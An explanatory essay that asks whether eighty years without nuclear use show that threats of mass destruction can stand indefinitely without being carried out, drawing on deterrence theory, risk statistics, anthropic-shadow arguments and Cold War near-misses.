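# Nuclear deterrence as a precedent for threats of mass destruction that are never carried out

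## What the argument from nuclear deterrence claims

Nuclear deterrence means threatening nuclear attack to stop another state from doing something, most often from attacking first. The United States and the Soviet Union organised their Cold War rivalry around it, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since August 1945. This record is relevant both to present strategy and to whether far-future societies, much more powerful than ours, could threaten each other with ruin more or less permanently without ever carrying out the threat.

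### Threats and their kinds

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* gives his definition of a *threat* as "no more than a communication of one's own incentives", meant to impress on the other side what will follow automatically from its act. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made such a threat in 1959 when he said that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent in tanks, according to a passage from Schelling quoted on the book-notes site Athenarium.

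A threat works only if it carries an assurance that compliance will bring safety, because someone who expects to suffer whatever he does has no reason to comply. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling stressed that the victim must see the pain as depending on his own behaviour.

A *standing threat* is one that a party keeps in force. For example, the United States threatened for decades to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. *Execution* means carrying out the threatened harm, whether deliberately, by accident or in the mistaken belief that the other side has done what the threat was meant to deter. A president who launched missiles because of a false radar warning would still have executed the threat.

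*Deterrence* uses a threat to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. For example, the Soviet Union aimed missiles at American cities so that the United States would not attack it. *Compellence* uses a threat to make someone act, give something up or stop what they are doing. In October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba, a demand backed by American nuclear forces on raised alert. Schelling seems to have coined the word "compellence", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017). McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes deterrence, which protects the status quo, from compellence, which tries to change it.

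Deterrence and compellence also differ in timing. *Deterrence and Compellence*, a UC San Diego lecture outline, describes deterrence as passive and indefinite, while compellence has a deadline. A deterrent threat can therefore stand for eighty years without anyone having to decide whether to carry it out, whereas a compellent threat soon requires that decision. The outline also notes that it is hard to know whether deterrence prevented an attack, since the other side may never have meant to attack.

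*Extortion* is compellence in which the threatener would have no reason to do the harm except as leverage. A nuclear state would be committing extortion if it told a harmless neutral country to pay tribute or lose its capital. The state would gain nothing from destroying the city and would never have considered it without the hope of payment.

*Mutually assured destruction*, or MAD, is a condition in which each side can destroy the other even if the other attacks first. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it once both had *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker.

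All of these threats depend on *credibility*, or how strongly the target believes that the threatener would act. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are convincing on their own, some need work to make them convincing, and some will look like bluffs whatever the threatener does. Few people doubt that a country will defend its own territory, but an American promise to risk Washington for the sake of Berlin was much harder to believe.

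### From Hiroshima to the end of New START

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Both countries later built thermonuclear bombs, which are far more powerful, and by the 1960s both had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines that an attacker could not count on destroying. Britain, France and China had also tested weapons by 1964, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them later. According to McCallion, the American and Soviet arsenals together grew to nearly 70,000 weapons before the Cold War ended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on ballistic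 missiles at high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

The record of threats that were never carried out starts after Nagasaki, which makes it look slightly better than it would with an earlier start. Eleven days before Hiroshima, the Allies told Japan in the Potsdam Declaration to surrender or face "prompt and utter destruction". They did not mention the bomb, but the only nuclear attacks in history followed an ultimatum that Japan had not accepted.

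Treaties limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for more than fifty years, until New START expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks, saying the two larger powers should cut first.

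Russian and American negotiators agreed that same week that new talks needed to start quickly, according to Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). Daryl Kimball found in December that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format, as he wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

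Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), but set no date for it and announced no plans for arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, considers the dialogue the only new element, since the same three countries, with Britain and France, had said much the same in January 2022. He also notes that all three remain under New START's old ceiling of 700 missiles and bombers. Washington and Moscow last exchanged figures in September 2022, reporting 659 and 540, and he estimates China's total at about 492. He proposes that each president pledge to stay below 700 as long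 as the others do.

New START limited the weapons but left the threats in force, so its end did not create or withdraw any threat. Its end does make the record since 1945 harder to use as a precedent, because legal limits covered well over half of those years and no such limits bind the United States and Russia now. Anyone who thinks the treaties helped prevent nuclear war has reason to be less sure that it will continue to be avoided.

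### Why the far future comes into it

Interest in a precedent comes from an argument about trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how humanity could reach a future that achieves most of its possible value. They doubt that people will all come to share the correct moral view, even after long reflection and with advice from superintelligent AI. They place more hope in trade between groups that want different things.

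The gains could be enormous. Suppose that most people want something like an ordinary utopia, with happy, free lives in familiar surroundings, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. In other cases, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could also make contracts unbreakable, which would remove lack of trust as an obstacle to deals.

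An ordinary trade leaves both parties better off by their own standards, but threats could undo those gains. In one example, Alice and Bob want different things and are bargaining. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't care at all. She can therefore commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. The animals suffer if Bob refuses, and he loses the use of the resources if he hands them over. Either way, he is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

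Alice is making a *value-destroying threat*, which is a threat to make the world worse by the target's values, regardless of the effect by the threatener's own. Carrying out such threats even on a small scale could do great harm, and a footnote to the essay gives the arithmetic. Suppose that executed threats consume 1% of all resources, in the worst possible way, and the other 99% goes to producing good things. If bad things weigh no more than good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of its maximum. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, its value falls to 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing.

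More generally, if bads count *w* times as much as goods, and executed threats take a share *s* of resources, the value of the future is (1 − *s*) − *ws*, which falls to zero when *s* = 1/(1 + *w*). At a weight of 10, executed threats would cancel the good if they took about 9% of resources. At a weight of 100, slightly less than 1% would be enough. The expected amount of execution therefore matters much more to someone who thinks the worst suffering outweighs the best happiness than to someone who thinks the two are symmetrical.

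Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if threats could be prevented, bargaining would fail to bring about a mostly-great future only on moral views that count value as rising in proportion to resources without limit. But if a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, they think the outlook is poor on most of the other views they consider too. They doubt that a legal system could solve the problem, since current blackmail laws do not prohibit every value-destroying threat. They admit that they have not studied the subject closely. Few people have written publicly about it, partly for fear that spreading the ideas would make such threats more likely.

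Someone could reply to their section on threats by arguing from precedent that rivals have held catastrophic threats over each other for generations without carrying them out. The section itself does not appeal to nuclear deterrence, either as reassurance or as a warning.

Even if that reply succeeds completely, it answers only half of the worry. A history of threats that nobody carried out might show that *s*, the share of resources that goes to executed threats, would be close to zero. It offers no reassurance about threats that work because the target gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the right values may be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out.

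### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Catastrophic threats have stood for decades without execution.** This is a claim about history, and its force depends on how many threats one counts and how long each of them stood. War between nuclear-armed states does not refute it so long as neither side uses a nuclear weapon. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, SIPRI reports, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

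2. **This reflects stability and not luck.** If the chance of execution in any one year was tiny, eighty quiet years are what we should expect. But a fairly dangerous arrangement will also produce a quiet run some of the time, and the people who live through one cannot easily tell which kind they are in. The threats may also have had little to do with the result, if no adversary seriously wanted to do what they forbade.

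3. **Identifiable conditions produced the stability.** Without a cause to point to, nobody can say where else the result should hold. The deterrence literature supplies several candidates. Each superpower could strike back after an attack, and its leaders expected their own country to burn if they started a nuclear war. Most of the threats that lasted asked the other side only to refrain from something. The same few governments also dealt with each other year after year and had reputations to consider.

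4. **Those conditions would hold among advanced civilizations.** These are societies with technology far beyond ours, perhaps run by AI systems or made up of them, that bargain with each other and can destroy what the others value. Alice and Bob already make an awkward fit. An American president who ordered an attack on Moscow would have expected to lose American cities in return, while Alice loses nothing she cares about when she mistreats animals. She also wants Bob to hand something over, and leaving her alone will not satisfy her. And where nuclear weapons destroy things that people value, Alice proposes to create something that Bob abhors, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think would usually give her more leverage for the same cost.

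## What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

The *hazard rate* of a standing threat is the chance per year that someone carries it out, given that nobody has done so yet. The simplest assumption is that this rate, *h*, has been constant for nuclear weapons since Nagasaki. The chance of getting through *T* years without a nuclear attack is then e^(−*hT*). From August 1945 to December 2026, *T* is about 81.

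The higher the annual rate of nuclear war, *h*, the less likely 81 years without one would be. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−81*h*) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they would not reject, 3.7% a year. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so dividing 3 by 81 gives the same answer, a shortcut called the *rule of three*.

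Rates well above 3.7% are therefore hard to defend, but choosing among lower rates is much harder. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear attack is 44% at a rate of 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Yet the chance of going a thousand years without a nuclear attack is 37% at the lower rate and about 1 in 22,000 at the higher. The argument from precedent depends on a rate of around 0.1%, and eighty years are too few to establish that.

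### From eighty years to a thousand

A best estimate of the rate, unlike an upper limit, requires an assumption made before looking at the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *n* trials with *s* events, his rule gives the chance of an event on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Engineers use the same formula for equipment that has never failed, because dividing zero failures by the number of trials would imply that it never will. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), for example, applies it to sensors that should detect an intruder. If each of the 81 years without nuclear war counts as a trial, the rule gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the coming year.

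It also gives the chance of a longer peace. If the yearly probability of nuclear war is *p*, the chance of 81 quiet years is (1 − *p*)^81, which averages 1/82 over all values of *p*. The chance of 81 + *N* quiet years averages 1/(82 + *N*). The chance of *N* more quiet years after the 81 we have had is the second average divided by the first, or 82/(82 + *N*). That is 50% for another 82 years, 7.6% for a thousand and 0.8% for ten thousand.

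If we knew that the rate was exactly 1.2% a year, the chance of a thousand years without nuclear war would be only about 1 in 180,000. Laplace's rule gives a higher chance because it allows for the true rate being far below 1.2%, and nearly all of that chance comes from those lower rates.

The 7.6% figure therefore depends heavily on the starting opinion. Treating all probabilities as equally likely means expecting, before any evidence, a 50% chance of nuclear war each year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. With the same 81 years, it puts next year's risk at 0.6% and the chance of a thousand years without nuclear war at 27%. Because the result changes so much with the prior, neither 7.6% nor 27% is a measurement.

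The length of the record also depends on the starting date. If second-strike capability kept the peace, only the years in which both superpowers had it count as evidence. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who has spent years trying to estimate the risk of nuclear war, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955. The mid-1960s are a better starting date for forces that could survive a surprise attack, which makes the record shorter.

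| Count starts in | Quiet years | 95% upper bound, per year | Laplace estimate for next year | Chance of 1,000 more quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 81 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 1955 | 71 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 1965 | 61 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

Starting the count slightly earlier changes the estimate more. If the count includes 1945 as a year with a nuclear attack, Laplace's rule gives 2/84, which doubles the estimate for next year to 2.4%.

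### Histories with nobody left to count

These calculations treat the 81 years as a fair sample, but only survivors can count them. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive today would look back on a history without one, however dangerous their world had been.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. Writing mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, they argued that past frequencies make the deadliest kinds look rarer than they are. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability *P* of happening in some period, and humanity has probability *Q* of surviving it. Given that we are here, the probability that the catastrophe lies in our past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). The true probability, *P*, is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q* times as large. If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, this factor is 5.5. It grows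 without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and they conclude that the absence of past catastrophes should give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly wipe us out.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth prone to supervolcanic eruptions, some of which could end all life, and Jill, who studies Earth's history from the safety of Mars. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. But in fact both know how many eruptions there were and that none ended all life. Jill would estimate the danger from the observed frequency, just as she would estimate a coin's bias by tossing it, and Thomas sees no reason for Jack to do otherwise.

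He accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but not the inference from it. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was one half in each period, and that only one eruption in ten left survivors, he should expect to find eruptions in only one period in eleven of his own past, because planets with more eruptions would mostly be dead. But life's long survival is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. This evidence cancels the factor of 5.5, so someone who finds eruptions in one period in eleven should not infer a true chance of one half.

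Thomas's argument depends on the principle that we should match our confidence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will exist. This principle conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, and he expects it to remain controversial.

For nuclear war the dispute makes little difference, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew what had happened. James Scouras, who studies nuclear risk at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) that such a war could kill billions but that there is no credible way for it to end the human race. If *Q* is 1, the factor that Ćirković and colleagues derive is also 1, and no correction is needed. Even if we read *Q* as the share of people who survive, a war that killed half of humanity would make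 the factor at most 2. The dispute would matter much more for threats that would leave nobody alive if carried out.

A more ordinary selection effect is harder to dismiss. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. Their survival is not evidence for the diet, because he chose them for having lived so long. Anyone who picks nuclear deterrence as a precedent because it has lasted risks a similar error. The sample should also include other attempts at deterrence, including failed ones. Hellman notes that in 1914 some Russians wrongly believed that backing Serbia would deter Germany from coming to Austria-Hungary's aid. The failure of that threat helped to start a world war, though the comparison is only partial because the threat was much less terrible than a nuclear one.

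### What it would take to last for ever

Scouras (2021) points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that any fixed yearly risk of nuclear use, however small, brings the chance of eventual use close to 100% given enough years. But in the book's last chapter, *Reflections*, he says such calculations need another look, because the risk will probably decline at some point.

The rate has to fall fast enough, though. When the rate varies, the chance of survival is e raised to minus the sum of the rate over all future years. That chance stays above zero only if the sum is finite. Laplace's rule gives a rate that falls too slowly. After *N* more quiet years, it would put the next year's risk at 1/(83 + *N*), which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. But the sum of those yearly risks grows without limit, like a logarithm, so the chance of unbroken peace also falls towards zero.

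Suppose instead that the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years. The rates over all future years sum to 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance that the threat is never carried out is e^(−0.72), or about 49%. Nearly all of the danger would come in the first few centuries. If the rate halved every 10 years, the chance of never seeing the threat carried out would rise to 87%, and if it halved every 200 years, that chance would fall to about 6%.

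To meet this condition in the 50-year case, the annual risk must fall to about 1 in 100,000 after five centuries and keep falling. For the precedent to help, the risk must fall while the threats remain in force. Disarmament could lower it enough, but ending the threats peacefully would not show that catastrophic threats can last.

### Whether the risk has fallen already

Nuclear attacks are too rare to show a trend, but there have been many ordinary wars. If nuclear weapons made the world more peaceful, large wars may have become rarer since 1945. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset first published a test of this idea in 2018 and describes it in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

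Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003, when there were five. To test whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated many histories, keeping the dates of all 95 wars but giving each war a death toll drawn at random from the whole period. The underlying danger never changed in these simulations, yet 62% of them contained a stretch of 64 years at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

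He then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars kept starting at the postwar pace, the peace would have to last about a hundred years past 2003 before it could be distinguished from chance by the usual 95% standard. If no large wars started after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled out that case.

Nassim Taleb reaches a similar conclusion in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), using a much longer history of violence. He finds that conflicts with at least 10 million casualties come 136 years apart on average, though the gaps vary enormously. If these conflicts arrive at random at that rate, a gap of 81 years or more would follow 55% of them.

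Neither result shows that the peace is an accident. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars, few of them large, are too few for a strong test, and that his analysis could miss a real change that was not dramatic. The test is also an imprecise way to judge nuclear deterrence, because it counts large wars anywhere in the world. War between the great powers could have become much rarer while more wars elsewhere kept the total from falling.

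Other researchers dispute Clauset's choice of units. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, prefer battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, which better reflect the risk to a randomly chosen person. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that the statistician Nils Lid Hjort looked at the same data and found that the clearest change came in 1965. Both superpowers acquired secure second-strike forces around then, which fits the case for deterrence, but a single date found by searching noisy data could fit many other explanations too.

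### Years, rivalries or crises

Dividing the record into months instead of years barely changes the estimate, since 972 months without nuclear war also give a risk of about 1.2% over the next twelve months. Counting rivalries or crises instead changes the estimate much more.

Several pairs of nuclear-armed rivals have faced each other at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have done so for 77 years, each of them has faced a nuclear-armed China for 62, and India and Pakistan have faced each other for 28 since their tests of 1998. Over these 229 years of rivalry in total, the rule of three lowers the upper bound on the chance of nuclear war to 1.3% per pair per year. Someone might apply this figure to two new parties that threaten each other. The upper bound for the world as a whole is higher, about 5% a year, because it combines the risk from all four pairs.

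The lower bound also assumes that each pair's risk of war is independent of the others', but Clauset cites considerable evidence that it is not. The three pairs formed by Washington, Moscow and Beijing overlap, and a crisis in one can ease or worsen tensions in the others. The record therefore amounts to somewhere between 81 and 229 years of independent evidence.

Crises may be a better unit than either, since most years give no leader any reason to use nuclear weapons. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk in the 66 years up to 2021, but only 0.13% of the time. On that view, a calm year adds very little evidence, and the eighty years contain only a handful of real trials. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next severe crisis ends in nuclear use is one in three after surviving one such crisis and one in twelve after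 surviving ten. Even after ten, the 95% upper bound is 26% per crisis.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known nuclear crisis, yet its participants disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to Scouras, President Kennedy put the odds that the Soviets would go to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at no more than 1 in 100.

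Years are the right unit for the argument's first premise, which is about how long the threats have been in place. But the second premise, that the peace reflects stability, is about how people behave when they have a reason to carry out the threat, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Published estimates

Counting years without nuclear war settles little, so researchers have tried to build estimates from smaller steps. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) breaks the path to war over Cuba into four steps. He counts three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off a major crisis, a rate of 6% a year. He gives each event a one in three chance of doing so, and each crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% risk of nuclear use a year. Including the last step, escalation to full-scale war, he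 estimates the risk of such a war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

That covers only one route to war. For all routes together, he later settled on about 1% a year. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that means about 1.1% and 17% a year. At 17% a year, the chance of disaster within four years is slightly more than half, so the absence of nuclear use since the invasion is only mild evidence against his wartime estimate.

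*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting report from 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, almost fifty times lower than Hellman's wartime rate for the same conflict.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, look only at wars that start because the United States or Russia mistakenly believes it is under attack. They use a *fault tree*, a diagram of the failures that must combine to produce an accident. For such a war to start, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to treat it as serious enough to brief the country's leader, and the leader has to order a launch before learning that the alarm is false. They give each step a range of possible rates or probabilities, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range for the overall risk of such a war.

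The assumption about when leaders might believe a false alarm is especially important. In the main case, they might believe one even in calm times. The alternative limits this to crises, which removes every calm-period path to war. Records of American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 provide evidence about the early steps on these paths, but there are no comparable records for the last step because no leader has ever launched on a false warning.

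Surveys of experts avoid these calculations but produce no more agreement. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20%, or 2.2% a year, but Scouras points out that individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the largest survey so far, Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public said 10%. Respondents divided the risk fairly evenly among five rivalries, giving slightly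 more to Russia and NATO than to any other.

Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of some nuclear attack over the next twenty years. Part of the gap between this figure and the respondents' forecasts comes from definitions, since a single bomb on a military base would carry out the threat but would not kill 10 million people. The rest reflects the respondents' beliefs about how nuclear states behave. Those who gave low figures often pointed to the long success of deterrence, so their forecasts already rely on the record since 1945 and are not independent evidence of what that record proves.

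## What near-misses show

In a few episodes, officers or leaders believed for some minutes, or came close to believing, that they had a reason to use nuclear weapons. These episodes are the best evidence of how people behave when they have such a reason.

A *near-miss* is an event after which few safeguards against nuclear use remained. A safeguard can be a second sensor that does not confirm the first, a rule that several officers must agree before firing, or a person who doubts the alarm. An event can therefore be terrifying without being very close to nuclear use, if many safeguards remained.

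Near-misses can be crises, false alarms or weapons accidents. In a crisis, leaders deliberately weigh nuclear use, or commanders in the field face the choice. Andrew Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists twelve episodes since 1945 in which top leaders considered using nuclear weapons. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, President Kennedy heard a briefing on a nuclear first strike against Soviet forces and asked how it would work in practice.

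Near-misses include false alarms, in which a warning system or an intelligence service reports an attack that is not happening, and weapons accidents, in which someone drops or mishandles a bomb or crashes an aircraft carrying one. The United States has had 36 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In 1968 a bomber crashed near the American air base at Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off. Bennett points out that a nuclear explosion so close to the base could have looked like an attack.

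### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, puts the number at three. The captains had spoken orders to use the weapon if an American attack breached the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

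The US Navy planned to signal submarines to surface by dropping small explosive charges. Washington sent this procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the captains later said it never reached them. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft tracked down the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped their charges. Its batteries were exhausted, and it had to surface.

In the best-known version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still under water, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused to consent. When the story became widely known in 2002, the archive's director said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to *Papers* in the Lawrence Journal-World.

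The archive's 2022 account places the worst moment on the surface rather than underwater. Savitsky climbed the conning tower at night and met searchlights, gunfire close to the boat and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead. He concluded that war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

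The American warning had failed to get through, and one calm officer, helped by a blocked stairway, prevented the launch. But the evidence for this is thin. The crew members who described the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public talk about it he left out his own part and never said that Savitsky had called for a nuclear weapon. It is also unknown how the US Navy would have responded to a nuclear torpedo.

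### A test that looked like an attack

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, raised its most famous false alarm on 9 November 1979. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test, and its output somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

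The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers compared the display with data from the sensors that were supposed to be feeding it. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

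Defense Secretary Harold Brown described these checks to President Carter in a memo preserved with William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers spotted contradictions within a minute and rejected the warning in under six minutes, without convening the higher-level conference that would have included Carter.

Accounts still conflict on how far the alarm went. Brown wrote that no American nuclear force went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD became confident after eight minutes that there was none.

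Even the date of the most dramatic moment is uncertain. Robert Gates, later CIA director, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when a third call told him that other systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to a false alarm in June 1980.

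### Two scares in the autumn of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Moscow time, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre that received the satellite data, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. An attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, he did not trust the new equipment, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket flames.

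Petrov doubted the satellites' false alarm, but he was not the last safeguard. He had no power to launch anything. A warning from him would have gone to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, and either could have waited for radar confirmation. How they would have reacted is disputed, since relations with Washington were very bad and Moscow feared a surprise attack. Petrov thought it was lucky that he was on shift that night.

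Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the steps for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. The exercise ended on schedule and the Soviet alert wound down.

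NATO had failed to consider how the Able Archer exercise might look from Moscow. Perroots showed restraint, although he did not know how worried the Soviet side might be. Specialists disagree about how worried it was. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board decided that the danger had been serious and that Perroots had made a lucky choice. Newly released documents have not settled the argument, and the National Security Archive (2014) notes that some people still doubt there was a real war scare. If they are right, the exercise tested almost none of the safeguards.

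### A rocket to study the northern lights

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, who saw what could have been a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, and his officers activated the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

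Most of what is known about Yeltsin's part comes from his own statement the next day, so it is hard to tell whether anyone in Moscow seriously considered a launch. The alarm went further up the chain of command than Petrov's did, but it was probably less dangerous, because Russia had no reason in 1995 to expect an American attack. Bennett thinks that false alarms outside a crisis are unlikely to lead to nuclear use by themselves, but he studies them because the same fault could be much more dangerous during a crisis.

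### Luck or good safeguards

Lewis and colleagues review thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002, including all five of these, and conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that on several occasions one person's judgement prevented nuclear use, often in defiance of the rules. They doubt that this can continue indefinitely or that it would happen in every nuclear-armed country. A government that credits its own skill for an escape has little reason to change anything, and Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear crises is itself dangerous.

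The French security analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) reached nearly the opposite view in *“On the brink”—really?*, after examining 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, with rare exceptions. He placed the incidents on a scale from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and rejected luck as the explanation.

Both sides accept that people usually chose caution, but they disagree about whether to count that as a safeguard. If almost any officer in Petrov's position would have doubted a warning of an attack by five missiles, then his doubt was about as dependable as a second radar, but if half of them would have passed the warning on, the outcome depended on who was on duty.

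The number of cautious choices is some evidence for Tertrais. Different people made them in different countries over several decades, which would be surprising if such caution were rare, though the selection effects discussed earlier weaken the inference a little. B-59 is the hardest case for him. If the accounts are right, Savitsky, a trained commander, called for the torpedo as soon as he believed war had begun, and the stairway was blocked only by chance.

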